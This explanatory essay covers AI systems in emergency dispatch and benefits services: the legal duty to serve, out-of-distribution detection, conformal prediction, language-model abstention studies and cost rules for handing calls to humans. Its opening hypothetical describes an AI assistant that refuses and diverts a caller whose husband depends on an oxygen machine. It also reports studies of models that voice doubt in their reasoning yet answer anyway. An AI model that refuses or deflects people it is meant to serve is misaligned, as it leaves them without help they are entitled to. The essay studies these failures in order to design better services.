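# AI in services that cannot turn people away, and how it should handle rare emergencies

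## Services that cannot turn people away, and where AI works in them

Emergency dispatch centers, public benefits offices and crisis lines have a duty to serve, which means that the law or the nature of the service obliges them to help everyone who properly asks, and refusal is itself a failure. AI systems now work in all three, mostly alongside human staff and occasionally in their place. Most of the cases they handle are routine. The hard cases are rare emergencies unlike anything in a system's training data. An AI system that is in doubt can decline with little harm in most settings, but in these services declining may leave a person in danger without help.

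In a hypothetical call, a woman rings her county's non-emergency number after a storm has cut the power to half the county, and an AI voice assistant answers. She tells it that the electricity is off and her husband's machine has stopped. The machine is an oxygen concentrator that runs on household current. He needs it to breathe comfortably, and before long he will need it to breathe at all. The assistant's developers trained it on thousands of calls about noise, parked cars and fallen branches. It classes her call as a report of a power cut, replies "I cannot help with that," and gives her the electricity company's number. The reply is accurate, but she spends the next twenty minutes in the company's phone queue.

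### Where the duty comes from

An ordinary business may turn a customer away. The English Court of King's Bench confirmed this in 1793, but said that common carriers (who transport goods or people for the general public), porters and ferrymen were "bound from their situations in life to perform the work tendered to them" (quoted in Public Discourse, 2022). Innkeepers had the same duty.

*The Innkeeper's Tale* (Bogen, 1996) traces innkeepers' duty to accept travelers to fear of crime. Roads were dangerous, travelers carried goods worth stealing, and a stranger could not easily tell whether a host was honest. In 1345 a London lodger named William Beaubek successfully sued his innkeeper over a strongbox that vanished from his room, on the principle that every innkeeper answers for the goods of his guests. English courts later held innkeepers liable for such losses without proof of fault, and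 the public's right to a room grew out of that liability. Bogen rejects a common explanation, that innkeepers had a monopoly because a traveler at nightfall had only one inn to choose from. He points out that the duty was firmly in place by the early seventeenth century, when English judges were arguing about whether the country had too many inns.

Roman law held innkeepers liable but did not require them to admit everyone. Justinian's Digest defended this harsh rule on the ground that an innkeeper could choose his guests, and he could also require a waiver before giving them a bed. A host who must admit everyone can neither refuse the risk nor disclaim liability for it, and a dispatch center today is in roughly the same position.

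Gas, electricity and telephone companies later came under similar obligations. Rossi (1998), in *The Common Law "Duty to Serve" and Protection of Consumers*, asked whether those obligations could survive once regulators opened the industries to competition, and if so, who would bear the cost. In New York, consumer advocates had already sued the state over how retail competition was affecting access to gas, which many people there needed for heating. A duty to serve costs money because it covers customers no company would choose to serve, and a protected monopoly can spread that cost more easily than a firm with rivals.

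The closest modern equivalent of the innkeeper's duty is the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, or EMTALA, which the US Congress passed in 1986 amid reports of hospitals sending away patients who could not pay. It applies to hospitals with emergency departments that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, as nearly all do. These hospitals must examine anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for treatment, and may not delay the examination to ask about insurance. If the examination reveals an emergency, the hospital must stabilize the patient or arrange a proper transfer. Before the hospital transfers an unstable patient, a physician must ordinarily certify that the benefits outweigh the risks, unless the patient requests the transfer in writing. In either case, the receiving hospital must have room and agree to take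 the patient.

EMTALA is a useful pattern for automated services because it regulates handovers as well as refusals. Under its logic, giving someone another phone number is not a proper handover. Nobody examined the woman in the blackout or took steps to stabilize her, and nobody at the other end had agreed to take her.

Other services have a different basis for their duty to help. Benefit statutes typically entitle anyone who meets their conditions to the benefit. Crisis lines often have no comparable statute, and their duty comes from advertising that a person in despair can call and someone will respond.

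### Where the law stops short

Under the public duty doctrine, which judges developed in many US states, an individual cannot claim damages when a government fails in a duty it owes to everybody. In *How Does the Special Duty Rule Apply to Emergency Response?*, Varone, a lawyer and retired firefighter, explains the worry behind the doctrine by imagining a ladder that reaches 100 feet when the rescue needs 110, or a nearest crew that is already at another fire. If every such shortfall supported a lawsuit, the government would become the insurer of every injury.

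The usual exception to the doctrine is a special relationship. An official must promise help to a particular person, knowing that the person will rely on the promise, and the person must reasonably rely on it and be harmed as a result. Varone's example is *Odie v. City of Gary*, from 1994. Mrs. Odie called for an ambulance because her husband was having trouble breathing. When none came, she and her son called three more times. Each time the dispatcher assured them that it was on its way, despite knowing that nobody could locate it. The ambulance took more than 40 minutes, and the family could have driven to a hospital in five. They needed the dispatcher to admit that the service could not help while they still had time to act.

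Telling a caller "I cannot help with that" is harmful when it ends the conversation and leaves them no better able to find help.

Washington State has narrowed the public duty doctrine. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (Yu, 2023), the state's supreme court considered the case of a woman who called 911 because her husband would not wake. She gave the right address, and the dispatcher passed it on within a minute. The crews assumed the call came from a nursing home they often visited, drove past the couple's building to get there, and reached the husband about 16 minutes after the call began. He survived a heart attack, allegedly with brain damage. The court held that once the city had begun to respond, it owed the couple reasonable care under the common law, the judge-made law that also binds private persons, and that the public duty doctrine covers only duties set by statute or ordinance. It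 left open whether the city had been careless. The vote was five to four, according to Fire Engineering's *Death of the Public Duty Doctrine*, and other states limit the doctrine differently.

Yu distinguished *Cummins v. Lewis County*, a 2006 Washington case in which a caller named the medical emergency, gave a street address and hung up before asking for help or hearing that any was coming. The court found that the county had no duty to send aid in those circumstances.

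Together, these cases create an awkward incentive for anyone who automates a phone line. A service can be liable if it promises help or leaves a response half-finished, but often isn't if it stays silent. A legal department might therefore prefer software that commits to nothing, which is the behavior most likely to fail a caller in trouble. The cases all involved human dispatchers, so they don't settle whether a synthetic voice that tells a caller "help is on the way" makes a promise on the city's behalf. Varone warns fire departments against treating protection from lawsuits as a guide to good practice, and the same warning applies to software. The courts enforce only part of the duty to serve, so most of it depends on how people design and run the service.

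### Five ways to fail

Refusal is the plainest breach of the duty, and probably the easiest to count. In the Odie case, delay did the harm. In the Norg case, the delay followed from a wrong action, because the crews drove to the wrong building. In the blackout, the caller needed an ambulance but was diverted to a lesser service and given a phone number. A benefits office does the same when it sends a claimant with an urgent problem to a general help page.

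An outage, the last of the five, stops the whole service at once. Outage rates at 911 centers are rising, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). The survey it presents was conducted by NENA, a professional association, and Carbyne, which sells call-handling systems to the centers. One of the 1,379 respondents, quoted by EMS1, said "there is no pause button in 911." Backup arrangements can limit the effects of an outage. When Hurricane Helene interrupted 911 connections in North Carolina, AT&T's emergency network routed calls to neighboring agencies, according to a company announcement in Public Works (2026).

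The distinction matters because an assistant whose managers forbid it to refuse may start diverting callers instead, which improves the service's record on refusals by committing another kind of failure. A diverted call looks like a success in the call log because the assistant answered, gave correct information and ended the call in under a minute. Only someone who later learns what happened to the husband would mark it as a failure.

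### Why these systems cannot simply decline

A general-purpose chatbot works under easier conditions than services that cannot turn people away. Someone who is refused a legal opinion can rephrase the question, search the web or ring a lawyer in the morning. Developers accept some needless refusals to reduce harmful answers, which is reasonable for many requests as long as the user has time and somewhere else to go. A person whose husband is short of oxygen has little time, and a person whose benefit has stopped cannot apply to another government. The same language model can be used in a recipe app and on a benefits line, but an overcautious refusal does more harm on the benefits line, where someone may lose a month's rent.

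Such a system should not always produce an answer, because bad medical instructions can kill, and in many calls software should not make the decision. But the duty does not allow it to withhold a decision and do nothing more. To *refuse*, or abstain, is to give no decision or help and pass the case to nobody. To *hand over*, or defer, is to pass the decision to a human or another authority. A transfer into a queue that no one is working falls between the two, but for the caller it is much closer to refusal.

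While waiting for a human to review a case, the system may be able to take a *provisional action*, a step that protects the person now and that the human can reverse after reviewing it. Sending an ambulance to the blackout address would be one, since a dispatcher can call it back. A *fallback action* is what the system does when it is not confident and no human is available in time. Every system has one, even if nobody designed it, such as the dial tone a caller hears when the software crashes.

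Both kinds of action require judging urgency, which emergency services call triage. *Under-triage* means rating a case as less urgent than it is, as the county's assistant did. *Over-triage* means rating it as more urgent than it is. Over-triage also causes harm when ambulances run short, because a crew at a false alarm is unavailable for a real emergency. Treating every odd call as a top emergency would therefore hurt other callers, most of all on a night like that of the storm.

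### Rare emergencies and unprecedented ones

Machine-learning systems learn their behavior from examples. The *training distribution* is the mix of cases that those examples represent, meaning which kinds appear, how often and in what form. An *out-of-distribution case* differs from the data a system was trained and tested on in ways that affect the right answer. A call from a street that appears nowhere in the data is not out-of-distribution for that reason alone, because the street name doesn't change the help the caller needs. The blackout call is out-of-distribution even though its words ("power," "off," "machine") are all familiar, because the assistant never saw anyone give the right response to a call that sounded like this.

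To an experienced dispatcher, though, the same call is a rare but known emergency. People who depend on powered medical equipment at home lose power in storms, and services can write instructions for it. Developers could find past examples, add them to the training data and measure how the assistant handles them. If they have not done this, handing the call to the dispatcher solves the problem, because the dispatcher has the knowledge that the software lacks.

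In another version of the story, the power stays on, but a faulty software update shuts down every home ventilator of one make on the same night. Nothing like it has happened before, so dispatchers have no protocol for it, there are no recordings of it, and nobody can estimate how often it occurs. Handing a call to a human helps less in this case, because the human has no experience of such an emergency either. The human can still do things the assistant may not be able to, such as ringing the manufacturer, noticing that the last six calls were alike, or breaking a rule that plainly does not fit. But the human is also improvising, and may have many callers waiting.

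More and better examples help with rare emergencies, but unprecedented ones have no examples to collect. For those, a service has to rely on general habits: recognizing that something is wrong, protecting the person first, and getting the case to somebody with the authority to depart from standard procedure.

### What AI does in these services at the end of 2026

The most recent figures come from American 911 centers. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, in which 42% of centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. The 42% includes trials and evaluations, so it is only an upper limit on live use. SecurityInfoWatch's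 *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to cover the same survey, and its figure is probably higher because "exploring" includes more centers. It attributes the research to the professional association APCO International and the company RapidSOS. RapidSOS markets AI to 911 centers, as the announcement in Public Works shows, so it benefits if adoption appears rapid.

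AI's work in these services ranges from transcribing calls to deciding who gets benefits. Transcription and translation software gives the call-taker text to read, but the call-taker still hears the caller and makes the decisions. Advisory software prompts the call-taker during the call; the Seattle Fire Department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). Screening software answers first and determines which callers reach a person. New Orleans uses it for some calls about car crashes that someone has already reported (Poltorak, *911 gets an AI assist*, 2026). Software that makes the final decision is more familiar in public benefits, where it can determine who qualifies and how much they get. The European Union's AI Act lists both emergency-call triage and eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk uses.

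US agencies prefer the term "decision support." CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency, uses it for AI in 911 centers and presents the technology as a way to ease staff shortages and tight budgets. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, applies the same term to tools that automate the initial detection and triage of calls. The term understates the software's role. If software puts a call at the bottom of the queue and nobody checks the queue for half an hour, the software's ranking has determined how long the caller waits.

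Non-emergency lines seem the lowest-risk place to start using AI, and many centers are starting there. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centers using AI to take these calls, and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch is phasing in a multilingual system for them. There is a strong case for this, since every noise complaint that software handles frees a call-taker for more serious calls. But a call to a non-emergency line can still be an emergency, because people misjudge their situation, don't want to make a fuss, or mention the important thing last. The woman in the blackout chose the non-emergency line because she thought she was reporting a power cut, and only the assistant was in a position to notice that her situation was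 more serious.

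## How a system can notice that a case is unlike its training data

The assistant that answered the blackout call had no way to mark the call as doubtful. Engineers can add one, usually a *detector*, which is a program that scores each incoming case and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Whether the detector works depends partly on how the case differs from the training data.

### Kinds of shift

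Let x be what the system receives, such as the words of a call, and y the right response. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of x changes but the relationship between x and y stays the same. For example, a caller may report a heart attack in an accent that was missing from the training recordings, but the right response is still an ambulance. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for triaging emergency calls in Caribbean-accented speech, allows for transcription getting worse during hurricanes and earthquakes, when there are more calls than dispatchers can answer. In such cases, the software should mostly handle unfamiliar speech without flagging it, since a flag on every unfamiliar accent would only slow those callers down.

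A new kind of emergency, such as a faulty update that stops every ventilator of one make, is harder because the system's list has no correct category for it. Machine-learning researchers call this *semantic shift*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) states that a model facing it has "no hope of reaching a correct label."

Base rates can also change, so that familiar kinds of case arrive in different proportions. In *concept drift*, the same signs require a different response than they used to. For example, a cough and mild fever would have suggested a cold or flu to a nurse in early 2019, but by April 2020 the nurse also had to consider COVID-19. A detector that looks only at the inputs cannot catch pure concept drift, because the symptoms themselves have not changed.

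Real events combine these. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on 40,309 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital, in England, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. When Covid-19 arrived, fewer people came in with minor wounds, and the share of patients who needed a bed rose sharply. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case, here an admitted patient, above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from different patients and how much from concept drift. Average precision, another common measure, rose only because more of the patients were being admitted, so a hospital tracking that measure alone would have wrongly concluded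 that its model was improving.

The decline was mild even in a severe pandemic, which is somewhat reassuring. But this result comes from one hospital, and *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that researchers have done little research on how well such models perform over time.

### A threshold on the model's confidence

The detector that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the classifier already produces. A classifier gives each category on its list a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The detector flags the case if the highest probability is below, say, 0.7.

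This method is weak because the model has to divide its probability among the categories it has. If the county's assistant must choose between noise, parked cars, fallen branches and power cuts, the blackout call could easily score 0.98 for "power cut," since nothing in it suggests the other three. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane. The opposite error is also common. A call about a branch that has fallen on a parked car is routine, but it gets a low score because it fits two categories.

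Li and colleagues measured this on 14 image models. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed without a flag, and found that scores based on the model's confidence missed over 60% of images unlike the training data on average. They also tested a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96% accurate on data like its training data, but the detectors missed over 90% of sentence pairs from two other collections. One of those collections poses the same task as the training data, so many of the misses there may have been harmless.

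### Distance in the model's internal representation

Before a neural network picks a category, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Cases that the network treats alike have representations that lie close together. A distance detector uses the training examples to compute the center of each category, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how the examples spread around their centers. For each new case, with representation z, it calculates the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to every center, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), and keeps the smallest. The Σ⁻¹ term makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training examples hardly vary. A large result means that the case is far from every category in the training data, even if the classifier is confident.

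A distance score can flag an unfamiliar case only if the network represents what makes that case different, and a network learns the features that help with its training task. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It represented the dogs much like cats, and the distance score separated them from familiar images barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Similarly, if an assistant never had to tell a dead refrigerator from a dead oxygen concentrator, its training has not pushed it to represent them differently.

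Irrelevant features also make detection worse. When the researchers restricted the score to the directions that best separated one set of foreign images, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but those directions made the detector worse on other sets. Nobody can choose the right directions before seeing the emergency. Larger models do better because they learn more features, but the improvement with size is slow.

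### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points, or to slightly perturb copies of one model, then run them all on each case and measure how much their answers differ. Training should make the models agree on familiar cases, while their answers to unfamiliar cases can differ.

Some good evidence for this comes from robotics. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares perturbed copies of a model that controls a robot, and predicts failed tasks with an average AUROC of 0.866. Sampling several actions from a single model scored 0.814 but gave warnings somewhat earlier.

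However, models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps. Five assistants that had all learned from the county's routine calls would probably agree that the woman was reporting a power cut. Li and colleagues add that as ordinary data accumulate, the models converge and disagree less, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Each year of routine calls could therefore make a detector that relies on disagreement less sensitive to a new emergency.

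### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is attractive to regulated services because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It needs a trained model and a calibration set, which is a collection of past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, compute a score for how badly the true answer fits the model's output, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
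2. For a 90% target, sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

The result is a set of answers, such as "stroke" alone or "stroke or intoxication." A large set indicates uncertainty, so a service could send every case with more than one answer to a human. The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

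The guarantee holds only if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable, as with cards in a shuffled deck. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common." A new kind of emergency violates it by definition, because it comes from a different distribution than the calibration cases. In the ventilator failure, the true answer is not among the candidates, so no prediction set can contain it.

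Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the true answer, on eight supply-chain classification tasks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The target was 90%. Coverage fell to between 12% and 22% on three tasks, ended between 73% and 87% on four others, and stayed at 99.9% on one. On the three tasks with the lowest coverage, the sets also got smaller, so a person using set size as a warning would have seen growing certainty. Standard statistical tests detected shift on all eight tasks, so they could not distinguish the tasks with severe failures from the one where coverage held. How heavily a model relied on a single input did predict the severity, though mainly for gradient-boosted decision trees.

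Adaptive versions of conformal prediction loosen the cutoff as errors come in. Lee found that this restored much of the lost coverage, but on one task the prediction sets grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, which would be useless to a dispatcher. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports the same trade-off between coverage and set size in image classification. Adapting also requires feedback about the right answers, which arrives late in a fast emergency.

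A change in base rates alone can break conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled its test data so that only the mix of labels changed, and the guarantee no longer held. The guarantee is also an average over all cases and does not apply to each class separately. If one call in 10,000 is a novel emergency, a system can get every such call wrong and still meet its 90% coverage guarantee.

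### Strange cases and wrong answers

The operators of a service want a warning when its software is about to respond badly. Detectors mostly measure whether the case is unusual or whether the model is uncertain which category it belongs to, and both can be poor guides to whether the response will be wrong. Someone who reports a kitchen fire in rhyme is unusual but easy to help, while the assistant mishandled the blackout call even though it sounded ordinary.

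The core of the critique by Li and colleagues is that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors, and other work supports this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs are generally worse at detecting a model's errors. The robotics work found the same mismatch, since robots often succeed at a task in situations that look unfamiliar.

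Two obvious ways to improve detection have drawbacks. *Outlier exposure* means training a model to be unsure about a collection of odd examples. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their tests but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered form. The equivalent on a phone line would be detecting unusual calls better but handling unfamiliar accents worse. They also tried adding an "anything else" category. A model that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, correctly put bottles and cans in that category but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice. A developer who fills such a category with last year's unusual cases prepares the system mainly for similar ones.

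The critique is persuasive for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, its main subject. It is less persuasive for large language models, which have been trained on enough text to connect a power cut with the failure of an oxygen concentrator. The better test for them is whether they hold back when they lack the information to answer.

### Whether language models hold back when they should

In this research, *abstaining* is broader than refusing. It includes saying that a detail is missing or that a question is based on a mistake. A service could respond to either by asking a question or handing the case over.

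*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with details missing, some models almost never abstained when they should have. This is alarming for anything like triage, but the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

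Some newer results are better. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models that did well on complete questions abstained only 18.6% to 41.4% of the time when a premise was missing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, raised one model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. But its reasoning mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some questions that it had identified as incomplete. Training it to write down whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it nearly closed the gap between these two rates.

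In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models most for success, less for a safe fallback and least for an error. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate dropped by only 3.1 percentage points. Those figures imply that the model trained this way declined at least 73% of the problems. That is a clear improvement in a mathematics tool, but the same rate on a benefits line would leave nearly three-quarters of claimants still needing help from somebody else, and the value of the improvement would depend on the arrangements for receiving them.

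A high abstention rate can also reflect general caution rather than sensitivity to the case. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, separated the two with 194 multiple-choice questions in Arctic science. Eight current models saw each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a false one in its place, and could abstain both times. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing it raised abstention by about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. Exam questions about the Arctic are very different from emergency calls, but the paired design is the right one, and anyone buying an AI system for a phone line could ask for the same test with call transcripts.

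Recall of facts shows a similar spread. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of the model's answers were wrong, and when it did not answer correctly, it guessed more often than it abstained. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers in only about 4% of the cases they did not get right, so the ability to abstain is evidently separate from knowing a lot.

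*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail. It can answer an answerable question wrongly, or it can answer a question that nobody should answer as asked. Across five small models, output confidence predicted the first kind of failure fairly well but the second poorly, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the second kind, but much of that came from vocabulary differences between the answerable and unanswerable questions, since a plain word count scored 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false premises, the classifiers trained on internal states scored only 0.69 to 0.73, and output confidence was close to chance. The blackout call fits the second kind of failure, because the assistant accepted the caller's premise that she had a power cut to report.

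Instructions can change a model's behavior a great deal. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of AI models that direct robots, a defensive prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's average abstention rate from about 0.12 to 0.82. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that giving medical models an explicit option to abstain helped more than using larger models. But Wagner found that small models told to check premises wrongly challenged 57% of sound questions. A benefits assistant prompted this way might wrongly dispute the accounts of about half of honest claimants. Applying the instruction only when the internal signal was high tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

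### One million calls

When novel emergencies are rare, most of the cases that even a good detector flags will be false alarms. Suppose a dispatch center receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are novel emergencies. Its detector catches 95% of these and falsely flags 5% of the rest, which would be an excellent result by the standards above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel emergencies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
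| All other calls | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in 527 (0.2%) marks a novel emergency. A call-taker who investigated every flag would meet hundreds of false alarms for each novel emergency, and would have good reason to stop checking. For half the flags to be real, the detector could falsely flag only about one ordinary call in 10,500.

The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested would do worse. Their threshold also flagged 5% of ordinary inputs, so it would produce the same 49,995 false alarms. At the miss rate they measured on images, it would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 emergencies. Lowering the threshold to give staff fewer false alarms would miss even more emergencies.

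The numbers are much more favorable when emergencies are common and known. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a live system that sorts patients' messages for nurses. It has flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages (18.7%) as emergencies, which is plausible for a service where danger signs come up every day. After its designers replaced a flat list of danger signs with structured clinical rules, the share of emergencies it caught rose from 56.5% to 81%. Clinicians have since added 48 rules. Such rules suit rare emergencies that are already known, like the blackout call, but not the ventilator failure.

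### Pooling, outside signals and one more question

Several flags close together can be strong evidence of a common problem, even when each one is weak evidence. A million calls a year is about 114 an hour, so the detector above would raise around 6 false flags in an average hour. If the ventilator failure brought in 15 extra calls within an hour and the detector caught 14 of them, the hour's total would be about 20, which would almost never happen by chance. If the flagged calls also shared a word, such as the name of a manufacturer, a supervisor could see the common cause before any single call confirmed it.

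The Southampton researchers did something similar over weeks. They tracked how much each input contributed to their model's predictions. The contribution of patients' breathing rate peaked in the winter flu season and again in March 2020, when the model's AUROC had not yet measurably dropped. They suggest using such peaks as an early sign of viral illness in the community. They found this pattern retrospectively, already knowing the outcome, and changes in hospital procedure may explain part of it, so the approach is promising but unproven. Pooling also depends on a *correlated surge*, in which many unusual cases arrive at once because they share a cause, so it can't help a person whose emergency is the only one of its kind.

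Outside signals work by changing the base rate. An outage map can show that a caller's street has no electricity, and a register of homes with powered medical equipment, where one exists, can narrow the search further. Suppose that 1,000 calls come from the blacked-out streets and 20 of them involve such equipment. The same detector would catch 19 and raise 49 false alarms, so more than a quarter of its flags would be real. The storm would probably add false alarms, since many ordinary calls sound odd during one, but the share of real flags would still be far higher than one in 527, without a better model. However, someone must have thought to connect the map beforehand.

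The simplest remedy is to ask for the missing information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, show why this can work better than handing the whole case to a human expert. In their example, the right answer is one of four and depends on two yes-or-no facts. The software has only one fact, perhaps a vital sign, and the expert has only the other, perhaps the patient's own account. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing which of them decides can improve on that, because either one would still lack a fact. If the software asks the expert for the other fact and combines the two, it is right every time. When the service can ask only a limited number of questions, the best policy is to ask them in the cases where the answer should reduce the expected error most.

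Their software asks an expert, but the caller often knows the missing fact. Asking "Does anyone in the house depend on equipment that needs electricity?" would have settled the blackout call in a few seconds. An assistant can ask this of everyone who reports a power cut, and then it needs no detector. For unforeseen emergencies, a broader question such as "Is anyone unwell or in danger because of this?" is more likely to work.

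Software that decides when to ask a clarifying question is less mature. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a model's internal signals to trigger such questions in conversation. The trigger identified incomplete requests far better than chance, but signals learned from single questions did not carry over directly to dialogue. Emergency calls are dialogues, often with a frightened person who answers a different question from the one asked, so a fixed question in the script is safer for now.

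## Weighing action against handing over

Suppose the county's assistant has asked its question and learned that the husband's machine supplies oxygen. It can send an ambulance, pass the call to a dispatcher, or log a power cut and move on. Any of these could be a mistake, and the best choice depends on how likely a real emergency is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### The expected-cost rule

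Let p be the probability that a call is a true emergency. Let M be the loss from a miss, where someone who needed an emergency response did not get one, and let F be the loss from a needless response. We assume for now that no human is available and the system can only respond or not respond.

- If it responds, it is wrong only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F.
- If it does not respond, it is wrong only when there is one, so the expected cost is pM.

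Responding is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss from a missed emergency (M) is 1000 and the loss from a needless trip (F) is 10. A real service would have to estimate its own values. The system should then send help whenever the chance of an emergency is above 10/1010, or about 1%, so it should send help even when a call is 98% likely to be routine. Over 100 such calls, sending help every time would lose 980 on average through needless trips, while ignoring every call would lose 2000 through missed emergencies.

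An assistant that picks the likeliest category behaves as if the threshold for treating a case as an emergency were 50%. That would be right only if an unneeded ambulance did as much harm as a missed emergency.

The rule is related to one that the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 and developed further in 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Chow's machine could name a character or reject it, leaving somebody to read it by other means. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong name and d for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever the probability that its best guess is correct is below 1 − d. If d is 0.1, it names a character only when that probability is at least 90%.

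In Chow's rule, the penalty for a rejection is the same whatever the character turns out to be. But when an emergency call is handed over, the delay and the human's misses mainly hurt people who really are in danger, so the expected harm of handing over rises with p.

### Adding a human who takes time and makes mistakes

Suppose that a dispatcher misses 10% of emergencies and responds needlessly to 2% of other calls, and that each minute of waiting adds 30 to the harm in a true emergency. If the wait is t minutes, the expected cost of handing over is:

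p(100 + 30t) + 0.2(1 − p)

The 100 is 10% of M, and the 0.2 is 2% of F. Handing over is the best option when its expected loss is lower than both 1000p (the expected loss from treating the call as routine) and 10(1 − p) (the expected loss from responding at once). This is true for a range of p whose width depends on the wait.

| Wait for a human | Treat as routine | Hand over | Respond at once |
|---|---|---|---|
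| 1 minute | p below 0.02% | 0.02% to 7% | above 7% |
| 10 minutes | below 0.03% | 0.03% to 2.4% | above 2.4% |
| 20 minutes | below 0.07% | 0.07% to 1.4% | above 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | below 1% | never | above 1% |

As the wait for a dispatcher grows, the range of probabilities at which the system should hand over a call narrows from both ends. If a call has a 3% chance of being an emergency, the system should hand it over when the wait is one minute but send help itself when the wait is twenty minutes. Long queues are therefore a reason to give the software more independence, which is uncomfortable because queues tend to be longest on nights when unusual things are happening.

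With these numbers the band closes after 29 minutes and 20 seconds, but that figure is only a rough guide, because the formula adds the harm from delay even when the dispatcher then misses the emergency. If the harm from a missed emergency were 1000 however long the caller had waited, handing over would still be best at thirty minutes for p between about 0.2% and 1.1%, and the band would close at about 33 minutes.

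The band also depends on the dispatcher's error rate. If dispatchers missed half of the emergencies in the ventilator failure, the band at a one-minute wait would shrink to about 0.04% to 1.8%.

The calculation also suggests a use for the detector in the example of a million calls, where only one flag in 527, or about 0.19%, marked a novel emergency. That probability is far too low to justify an ambulance but falls inside the band for handing over at both one minute and twenty minutes, so a flag can be worth passing on even though it is nearly always false. This result is fragile, however, because the formula leaves out the dispatcher's time. If each handover used 2 units of that time, the lower edge of the band at one minute would rise to about 0.25%, and the flagged calls would fall below it. When the service added an outage map, more than a quarter of flags were real, which is high enough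 that the system should send help without waiting for anyone, provided that ambulances are available.

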